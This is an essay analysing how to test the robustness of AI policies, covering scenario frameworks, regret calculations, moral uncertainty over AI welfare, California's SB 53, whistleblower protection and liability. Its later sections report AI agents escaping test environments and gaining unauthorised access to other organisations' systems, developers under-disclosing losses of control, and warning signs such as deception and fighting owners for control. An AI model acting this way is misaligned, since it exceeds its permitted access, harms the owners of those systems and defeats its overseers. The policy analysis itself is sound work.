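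*Testing* a measure's robustness means specifying the futures, working out how the measure performs in each by a method that could have counted against it, and reporting where it fails. Someone who only thinks about the futures and concludes that the measure would do well is *asserting* its robustness. An assertion can be right, and a test can mislead if the model is bad, but a test has the advantage that other people can find the mistake.

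*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) concludes with "no-regret steps" that are closer to the asserted kind. The two RAND researchers surveyed existing AI strategies, identified the main difficulties in drawing up an American one, and described six archetypal strategies. They offer the steps as initial foundations for a comprehensive strategy. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it can't establish zero regret, which would require comparing each step with its alternatives in every future. Even a step that suited all six strategies might not suit every future, because the strategies describe what a government could choose to do rather than the conditions it might face.

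Sullivan and Feldman (2026) come closer to a test in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

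They expect several priorities to hold across most of these worlds: computing power, robotics and advanced manufacturing, a strong scientific and industrial base (including talent and energy), risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and cooperation with allies. They then describe what the United States might do in each world. Following two policies through the eight descriptions gives a rough check on how robust those policies are.

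| World | Export controls | Spreading US systems abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China racing | As strict as enforcement allows | Not discussed |
| 2. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China not racing | Not discussed | Selective, mainly to allies and partners |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China racing | Useless if China has its own chips and computing systems, otherwise a way to buy time | The main contest if China has its own chips and computing systems |
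| 4. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China not racing | Not discussed | Important, before China fills the gap |
| 5. Bounded AI, hard to copy, China racing | Valuable, if they don't hinder deployment abroad | Fast |
| 6. Bounded AI, hard to copy, China not racing | Not discussed | Careful, with safety ahead of speed |
| 7. Bounded AI, easy to copy, China racing | Less useful, and harmful in extreme cases | A core part of foreign policy |
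| 8. Bounded AI, easy to copy, China not racing | Not discussed | The main contest |

Export controls are clearly not robust, and Sullivan and Feldman don't include them among the lasting priorities. They do include spreading American systems abroad, but this means rapid expansion in some worlds and careful selection in others, so an official told only that it is a priority would not know which to do. Risk management is more robust. It has a role in at least the first six worlds, although the main concern shifts from losing control of AI in the worlds with superintelligence to misuse in world five.

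The gaps in the table are one reason to describe the essay as reasoning rather than a test. An essay can leave out a policy in a world where there is nothing interesting to say about it, whereas a simulation has to produce a result for every combination of policy and world. The essay also has no common measure of success for judging whether a policy's failure in world seven outweighs its success in world one. Sullivan and Feldman present the eight worlds as a framework for others to use. They want the National Security Council to stress-test policies against these worlds, starting from the one it thinks most likely and then guarding against the worst, while the intelligence agencies watch for signs that a different world is emerging.

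The framework is harder to apply to rules about dangerous models for two reasons. Loss of control comes up in several worlds, but the framework's three questions don't include whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding that question if superintelligence comes within reach, which may be late for a legislature that has to write safety rules beforehand. They also acknowledge that American policy can affect which world comes about. Export controls, for instance, may make copying harder. Comparing losses state by state, as a simple regret table does, can give the wrong answer if the choice of policy changes the odds of each state.

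Jackson (2026), also at RAND, expects in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that using AI will regularly cause accidents. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. Countries and firms would then be competing for net benefits, meaning the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country or firm that reached advanced AI late but managed the risks well could overtake one that got there first.

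Jackson describes four futures between radical abundance and cataclysm. All four assume large benefits from AI and differ only in the type and scale of the risks. Resilience may mainly protect profit margins in the milder futures, but in the harsher ones it may determine whether an organisation or even a state survives. Jackson considers measures ranging from individual and company action to national policy, modelled on civil defence and the preparations against terrorism after 2001.

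Simple arithmetic shows what testing this claim would involve. Suppose two countries each gain 10 units a year from AI, and the second starts two years after the first. The leader loses 4 units a year to accidents. The follower spends half a unit a year on resilience, which halves its losses to 2. The leader nets 6 units a year and the follower 7.5, so the follower draws level ten years after the leader began. If the leader loses only half a unit a year to accidents, the follower's half unit of spending saves it only a quarter of a unit a year, and it never catches up.

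Resilience is therefore not strictly a no-regret measure, but it may be a low-regret one. The follower loses only a quarter of a unit a year on it if accidents do little damage, and gains 1.5 if they do a lot. This makes Jackson's conclusion plausible, but it depends on how much resilience costs and how well it works. All four futures also assume large benefits, so they leave out the one in which AI disappoints and there is little to protect.

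Some researchers collect judgements from many people instead of relying on their own. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 29 European experts rated possible AI policies over two rounds in mid-2024. They tended to rate the most desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, as less likely to happen. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by AI, and reports the capabilities and plans that participants believed were necessary. Exercises like these can uncover problems that one author would miss, and a game at least makes people act on their plans. But they record what participants believe would work, and agreement among participants won't reveal an assumption they all share.

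### What a study of safety rules would need

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an RDM study of AI safety rules, though researchers in the field know of the method. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to it, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. RAND has used other methods to study AI policy. One of its studies uses game theory to examine when the United States and China would race towards artificial general intelligence and when they might cooperate, which concerns the countries' incentives more than the performance of particular rules. For a workshop on the future of AI, RAND (2025) combined history with "backcasting", in which participants imagine a future they want and describe how the world got there. Backcasting can produce ideas for policies,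 but unlike RDM, it doesn't search for the conditions in which they would fail.

The main obstacle is the lack of a reliable model of how AI rules affect outcomes. Water planners can calculate roughly how less rain affects an aquifer, and Sytsma could draw on economic theory about automation, but nobody has comparably reliable equations for how much a disclosure law reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A study would have to represent how developers respond to a rule, including whether some move abroad or ignore it, how often evaluators miss a dangerous capability, how soon others copy a restricted AI model, and how quickly a government can act. It would also need a fixed threshold for unacceptable harm, as Mogensen and Thorstad recommend for judging catastrophes.

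Records of past incidents would help with the more ordinary harms. Jackson lists cases in which AI agents leaked sensitive information or wiped companies' code, and cites earlier work with Frelinger that described plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Such records provide little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, so the analysts would have to try a wide range of assumptions for the worst outcomes.

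They could also use several models built on different theories. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* suggests agent-based models, which simulate the decisions of many separate actors, and system dynamics, which follows feedback between quantities such as investment and risk. If a rule failed under similar conditions in both, that result would depend less on either theory. If the models gave different results, legislators could see which assumption to investigate.

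Even a crude model can reveal a condition that a rule depends on. In the invented comparison of three rules, disclosure with emergency powers had a loss of 40 if models are dangerous, against 100 with no rule, which implies that it prevents 60% of the harm. That requires someone to recognise the danger from what the developer disclosed and the government to halt the model in time. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time, so the loss rises to 51 and the maximum regret to 31. Licensing, with a maximum regret of 30, becomes the minimax-regret choice. A legislature that preferred disclosure would have a reason to spend money on expert evaluators and a faster emergency procedure, since raising both rates to 80% would cut the loss to 36.

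## When the disagreement is about values

Expert evaluators can improve a loss table when people disagree about what a rule would do, but they can't help when people agree on the result and disagree about whether it is a loss.

Suppose AI agents work faster when the companies running them apply a constant penalty signal. A bill would ban the signal, so users would wait longer for results. Suppose also that the agents suffer under the signal and that everyone accepts this. One legislator thinks suffering matters no matter who or what is suffering. Another thinks lawmakers should count only human welfare. The two agree on the facts, so no measurement could settle whether the agents are moral patients.

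Real disputes about AI usually mix doubts about facts with doubts about values. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe a case where only the facts are in doubt. Someone can win ten dollars by pressing a button that tortures the person in a video, who has a 10% chance of being real and a 90% chance of being a robotic dummy. They think pressing it is clearly wrong, and the only doubt is whether there is anyone to harm. With AI, values are in doubt too. They argue that an agent with memory, goals and plans may have wellbeing even if it isn't conscious, because its desires can be satisfied or frustrated. Someone who thinks only felt experience matters could accept their whole description of the agent and still reject that conclusion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that nobody may ever resolve the question.

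A loss table for the penalty signal needs a column for each moral view. In this invented example, users lose 10 units under a full ban, and the signal causes the agents 100 units of suffering. Allowing the signal only for urgent work reduces the users' loss to 2 units and the agents' suffering to 20.

| Rule | Loss if only human welfare counts | Loss if all welfare counts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 |
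| Urgent work only | 2 | 22 |
| Ban | 10 | 10 |

The table looks like the earlier ones, but it works only if a unit of loss means the same thing in both columns. A third legislator might think it is always wrong to make a being suffer for someone else's convenience, however slight the suffering. On that view, the ban is permissible and the other two options are forbidden, and there may be no number to enter in the table. Minimax regret has the same problem because it also compares figures from different columns.

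### Weighing theories by credence

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend treating doubt about morality like doubt about facts wherever people can compare the theories involved. A person's *credence* in a theory is how likely they think it is to be true, and an option's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if the theory is true. The person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

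$$\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(a),$$

where $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$ and $CW_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ on that theory. With losses, this means choosing the lowest expected loss.

A legislator with credence $q$ in the view that all welfare counts would expect a loss of $100q$ from having no rule, $2+20q$ from the compromise and 10 from the ban. The compromise is best if $q$ is between 2.5% and 40%. Below that range the legislator should oppose any rule, and above it they should support the ban. Someone who is 90% sure that machines don't count should still vote to restrict the signal.

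Acting on whichever moral theory seems most likely is simple but ignores the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of an action that would help a human very slightly and do massive harm to animals of some species. A person with 49% credence that the animals matter would be reckless to go ahead just because the other view is a little more likely. The method's results also depend on how people divide up the theories. If a legislator with 60% credence in the view that only humans matter notices that it comes in two versions, each with 30%, the rival view at 40% becomes the most likely theory, even though the legislator hasn't changed their mind about anything.

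Weighing by credence can also favour an option that is wrong on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor, Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters significantly and that it doesn't matter at all. She can use a medicine in three ways. The first two are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, as the best hedge. Restricting the signal to urgent work hedges in the same way.

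The method was designed for one person, and a legislature has no single credence. But each member can do the calculation separately, and everyone whose credence is between 2.5% and 40% will reach the same answer. The calculation requires members to admit that the other side might be right, which someone who holds a moral view as a matter of faith may refuse to do.

A more technical objection is that the answer depends on how one theory's units convert into another's. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating theories equally by rescaling each one so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. In the example, the gap is 10 units if only human welfare counts and 90 if all welfare counts. With both gaps set to 1, a legislator with 10% credence in the wider view expects a loss of 0.10 from having no rule and about 0.19 from the compromise. On the original scale the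 compromise was better, with an expected loss of 4 compared with 10 for no rule. The ranking reverses even though the legislator's moral beliefs and the effects of the rules stay the same.

MacAskill and colleagues reject this kind of rescaling because it ignores what the theories have in common. Two theories that differ only on who counts presumably value human welfare equally, so a user's inconvenience should have the same weight in both columns. This is a good defence of the original table, but it works only for closely related theories. It provides no way to weigh inconvenience to users against breaking an absolute prohibition. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are nearly always impossible. MacAskill and colleagues think some are obvious and others may be impossible, and for the impossible ones they fall back on statistical rescaling or a form of voting.

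The other main objection is that a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the decision. Suppose companies come to run a thousand times as many agents while the inconvenience to users stays the same. With no rule, the suffering rises to 100,000 units, and the ban becomes the best option for anyone with more than 0.04% credence that the suffering counts. A legislator who is 99.9% sure that machines don't matter would have to vote for the ban. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a woman who is almost certain that insects feel nothing. Because about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any moment, she spends nearly all her time and money relieving their suffering.

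Absolute prohibitions make this worse. If breaking one is infinitely bad, any credence in the third legislator's view requires the ban. But someone could hold an equally absolute prohibition on putting a machine's interests before a human's. With some credence in both prohibitions, the expected values are undefined and the method yields no recommendation. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that a solution there will probably work here too. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as only ranking the options, which would keep infinite values out of the sum.

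MacAskill and colleagues also warn against drawing quick practical conclusions from moral uncertainty. The best-known argument of this kind is that people should avoid meat even if animals probably don't matter, because a slightly better dinner isn't worth the risk of a grave wrong. They reply that moral questions interact. For example, someone who counts AI agents' suffering may also have to count whatever is good in their existence. If a ban led companies to run fewer agents whose lives were good overall, that would be a moral loss that the table leaves out.

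### Letting theories bargain

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, though he called this a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it into a procedure in which the delegates negotiate and then vote. They expect a lottery to pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. They therefore expect even a small group to have some chance of getting its way, which gives the majority a reason to offer it something.

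In one example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The view she finds most likely, at 40%, counts only human welfare and favours the pie. Delegates for the other views object strongly to pork, and some also object to clams. Few delegates would put the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so it probably wins.

The penalty signal case is similar. Suppose 60 delegates count only human welfare, 30 count all welfare, and 10 hold the absolute prohibition. Without a bargain, 60 vote for no rule and 40 for the ban. The human-only delegates then expect a loss of 4 units, and those who count all welfare expect a loss of 64. If both groups vote for the compromise and the 10 absolutists still vote for the ban, the expected losses fall to 2.8 and 20.8. Both groups gain, and each can tell this from its own column alone. The absolutists can't dominate the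 outcome, because they have ten votes however serious they think the wrong is.

However, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They acknowledge that members of a real parliament would recognize this trick. If 60 of 100 real legislators cared only about human welfare, they could vote for no rule. If the minority had something to trade, such as support on another bill, a majority that would lose only 2 units might still accept the exchange.

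Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tested a more formal version based on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics. It selects the option that maximises

$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i},$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ on theory $i$, $d_i$ is the value on that theory if there is no agreement, and $p_i$ is the credence in the theory. Options that leave any theory worse off than no agreement are excluded.

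The result depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If failure means no rule, any restriction is a loss under the human-only view, so the signal remains legal. If failure means each view's worst outcome, bargaining leads to the compromise, the only one of the three rules that is better than that outcome under both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obviously correct way to choose the failure outcome when the bargaining is only a metaphor. In a legislature, failure normally leaves the existing law in place.

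They also found that the result can depend on whether the theories bargain over one decision or several at once. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of weighing theories by credence is better than bargaining, though bargaining is somewhat less prone to domination by theories with tiny credences. Newberry and Ord's parliament has a related flaw. When it takes decisions separately, its preferences can be circular, as happened with pairwise comparisons of regret. Combining every decision into one bargain would avoid this, but nobody could carry it out.

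### Agreeing on the rule and leaving the reasons open

The third response looks for agreement on particular cases instead of trying to combine the theories. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about the foundations of law can often agree on how to decide a case. He called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*.

The philosopher John Rawls had a similar idea, the *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious and moral doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. The agreement Sunstein describes is often about particular decisions instead, and can exist without a shared principle. In the case of the penalty signal, the legislators might all accept that needless suffering is wrong but would still disagree about whether this principle applies to machines. They could make more progress by discussing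 the signal itself.

Suppose the signal also makes agents hide their mistakes, and this harms users more than the delay would. Then a legislator who cares only about human welfare has a reason to support the ban, and so does one who cares about the agents. Neither has to estimate how likely the other's view is to be right, or convert its units of value into their own. But this works only because the ban benefits humans. With the figures in the original table, any restriction harms humans and brings them no benefit, so the two legislators have no restriction they can agree on.

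In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend such agreements on AI policy between researchers concerned with existing harms, such as algorithmic bias, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They recommend them where a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. Their examples include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. They also suggest restricting opaque systems that shape people's behaviour. The first group might support this because of commercial surveillance, and the second because a future regime could use such systems to fix its values permanently.

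Stix and Maas argue from history that experts have more influence when they act together. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering was another success. But nanotechnology researchers quarreled publicly in 2003, which turned their field into a caricature. These three cases make the argument plausible, but they are too few to establish how much unity mattered.

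Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, propose a more specific list for much the same two camps. Drawing on their research and conversations with advocates, they think both could support:

- more AI expertise and funding in government
- better science for measuring what AI systems can do and how risky they are
- independent audits, which the government could encourage by requiring certification for some of the systems it buys
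- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate
- disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management by developers of high-stakes systems
- clear liability for developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI

The five forecasters who wrote for Asterisk in 2025 also agreed on audits and disclosure. Most of the list would help governments gather information, which is easier to agree on than what to do about the findings. A duty to disclose the use of penalty signals, for example, would suit both legislators who worry about hidden mistakes and those who worry about the agents. However, both camps already want regulation, so their agreement is narrower than it may seem. Arnold and Toner present it as a way to overcome opposition from technology companies, which are not part of the agreement.

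### When someone has to apply the rule

Critics can object that this only postpones the dispute until an official or a judge has to apply the rule. Suppose the legislature bans signals that "cause distress" to AI agents, and a company develops a signal that distresses them without making them hide mistakes. Legislators who supported the ban to protect users would see no reason to apply it to this signal, but those who wanted to protect the agents would, so a judge who looked for the law's purpose would find two. The liability proposal has the same weakness, since each camp may have different harms in mind when it calls a system "unreasonably risky". The dispute also returns when an agency with limited staff has to decide which cases to pursue.

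Stix and Maas accept much of this. They call such agreements a stopgap and say it may be unclear where one will break down. They add that agreeing too early could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Their main remedy is to tie the agreement to concrete actions. The legislature could define the banned signal by its technical features, so that an inspector could check for it without deciding whether machines suffer or why anyone should care. But a company might evade a technical definition by changing the design slightly.

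Even so, a dispute about one new signal is narrower than a dispute about the moral status of machines, and judges often settle narrow questions without a complete theory. The legislature could also decide in advance who will rule on new designs and whether they remain legal until then. If the coalition later splits, the ban stays in force until a majority repeals it, although a hostile government could still withhold funding from the inspectors.

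## Rules that work whether or not AI models are dangerous

Evidence may eventually settle whether AI models are dangerous, but several legislatures have written rules without waiting for it.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and say people can control it without drastic laws. Of the risks they consider, they call *catastrophic misalignment*, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions and does enormous harm, the most speculative. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. They also expect a system that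 misunderstands its instructions to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

Others expect a capable system to behave well until nobody can stop it. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and derails policy.

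In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. People who expect catastrophe can see these incidents as early losses of control, while people who think of AI as normal technology can attribute them to poorly secured test environments. The incidents weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, which assumes that failing a test does no harm, because the harm happened during testing. But the known damage was limited, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to learn.

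### Published frameworks and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report "any critical safety incident" to the state's Office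 of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks for similar frameworks and reports. A federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules in place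 of the state's reporting duty.

These duties give officials an early warning if models are dangerous. If they are not, companies with large revenues have some extra paperwork, and a long run of assessments that find nothing would be a reason to relax the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor also want lawmakers to consider how much evidence a policy would produce.

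SB 53 also forbids a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This provision holds up especially well because it applies equally to a company that hides a danger and to one that exaggerates its model's powers.

The framework duty still depends on companies setting themselves a demanding standard. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but lets them decide much of what those frameworks promise, so a company with a vague framework is harder to accuse of breaking the law than one with a precise framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model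 releases*.

The reporting duty rests on a different, unstated premise, that near misses are rarely worth reporting. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law.

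### An incident with two explanations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

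The incidents could be explained by the partner's mistake in setting up the test, without which the models would not have reached anyone's systems, or by the models' willingness to do harmful things to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to both a failure of operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration mistake can't explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it.

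A duty to report such events would be useful whichever explanation is correct. If the models were at fault, regulators and other developers would learn about a behaviour to test for. If the test was at fault, the partner's other customers could check their own test environments. The organisations whose systems the models entered would want to know in either case.

A reporting duty should depend on what happened rather than why. A legislature could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, including during a test. The developer would not have to decide whether this counted as "loss of control", a phrase in SB 53 that can lead to disputes about why the model acted as it did.

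Such a duty works only if developers notice the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which evaluates AI models. It then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Even if SB 53 had covered the January incident, the 15-day limit would have started only when Anthropic discovered it in August. Later that month OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Monitoring would help developers notice incidents, though it would cost more than reporting alone.

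Voluntary disclosure is also a poor substitute. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not reported. If models are dangerous, that employee's warning could be the only one. If models are not dangerous, there will be less to report, and the main downsides of protecting whistleblowers are occasional mistaken complaints and the risk of exposing trade secrets. This is why whistleblower protection appears both in Narayanan and Kapoor's list of measures that would help whatever happens and in their later agreement with three of the *AI 2027* writers.

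SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law, or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection applies to "covered employees", whom the law defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who came across a problem while doing other work might not qualify.

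The words "catastrophic risk" reintroduce the contested question. Suppose an employee learns that her company's AI agent broke into a supplier's systems and that her managers concealed it. The supplier lost $2 million. To rely on the provision about public danger, she would have to link the break-in to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another law might protect her, but she would need legal advice before she spoke. In effect, the statute requires her to take a position on how dangerous AI is, which people with much more information disagree about.

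A sturdier provision would protect anyone working for the developer, including contractors, who reports a concealed incident or a false statement about safety. A court doesn't need a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe to decide whether an incident happened and whether the company concealed it. Whistleblower protection does nothing, however, about a danger that no one inside the company has noticed.

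### Liability that grows with the danger

In *Foom Liability*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a rule meant to work for people with very different estimates of the danger. *Foom* is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change, and its owners don't notice until it is too strong to stop. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he doesn't want policy to depend on his estimate or anyone else's.

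He reasons that for every disaster of this kind there should be many near misses, such as an AI system that tries to escape and fails. Making owners pay heavily for near misses would also encourage them to prevent the disaster. The liability would be *strict*, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so a victim would not have to prove that the owner was careless. The damages would be

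$$D = (M+H)\,F^N,$$

where $H$ is the harm to the victims and $N$ is how many of eight warning signs contributed to it. The signs are that the system was self-improving, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived intentionally, had negligent monitoring, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. The legislature would choose $M$, which is above zero, and $F$, which is above one.

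Suppose $M$ is $1 million and $F$ is 2. An AI agent with a wide range of tasks and a negligent owner causes $1 million of harm. Three signs are present, so the owner owes $2 million times 8, or $16 million. If the same harm came from a failed takeover with all eight signs, the owner would owe $512 million. Because few owners could pay that, Hanson would require liability insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, responded that if such a regime "were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping".

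Hanson expects the rule to cost little if the danger is low, because few incidents would have many of the signs, but this depends on the values chosen for $M$ and $F$. Many ordinary AI agents already have two of the signs, agency and a wide scope of tasks. If one of these agents made a booking error that cost a customer $1,000, and both signs contributed, the owner would owe about $4 million. Setting $M$ at $1,000 would reduce this to $8,000, but the owner would then owe only $512,000 for a failed takeover that did $1,000 of harm. Hanson accepts that people would still argue about $M$ and $F$. That argument is easier to settle than one about extinction, since legislators can compromise on a number, but the number they want will still depend on how dangerous they think AI is.

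The rule also depends on disasters being preceded by near misses that courts can recognise. An AI system that hides successfully leaves no near miss to punish, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise ordinary problems with liability: it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and the threat of damages may discourage useful development.

No American state appears to have adopted anything like Hanson's formula. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it passed, and describes lobbying by the technology industry. General law can still fill part of the gap. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which mentions AI. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, the surrender of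 profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change the company's practices.

A court could decide California's case against OpenAI without deciding whether AI threatens humanity, because it would ask whether OpenAI misled people and interfered with rights that the public shares. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case has only begun, so it doesn't yet show that general law can deal with incidents like the hack. General law also acts slowly and usually after the harm, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be irreversible.

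### Defences outside the models

A government can also make society harder to damage, whether or not AI models are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. It is hard to train a model to refuse to write fraudulent emails, because a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one. Filters that catch suspicious messages and browsers that block malicious websites work regardless of who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly address biological threats by screening purchases of dangerous materials. They expect such defences to protect against misaligned AI as well as human criminals.

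They group measures for *resilience*, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage, into four categories and call the first three "no regret":

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules and international cooperation
- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful events, and help for defenders to adopt AI
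- spreading AI more widely, through competition between developers and the open release of models

The first three categories, like RAND's no-regret steps, rest on judgement and are better described as low-regret. The case for them is still good: a hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker was an AI agent acting alone, a criminal using AI, or a criminal without it. The fourth category could backfire if superintelligence arrives, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

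The case for resilience rests on an unstated assumption that defence can keep up with attack. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that automated searches for software flaws favour defenders, who can find and fix the flaws first, though they added that this could change. The Carnegie report notes that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which shows that attackers could benefit too but not which side gains more. If models could get past any defence people could build, resilience would give people little extra time, though it would still be worth having against less capable threats.

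### Training-compute thresholds

California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (elementary calculations). A threshold like this looks robust because it doesn't depend on a claim that any model is dangerous, and a company can usually estimate before training whether it will cross it. If models are harmless, the rule burdens few companies. The Assembly's committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it targets developers using an extraordinarily high amount of computing power.

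The threshold passes the test if a drafter considers only whether AI models are dangerous. The fault appears when the drafter also considers which models are dangerous, because the threshold assumes that danger grows with the computing power used in training. If that assumption holds, the threshold catches the right models. If some dangerous models are small, the law misses them while it supervises large models that may be harmless.

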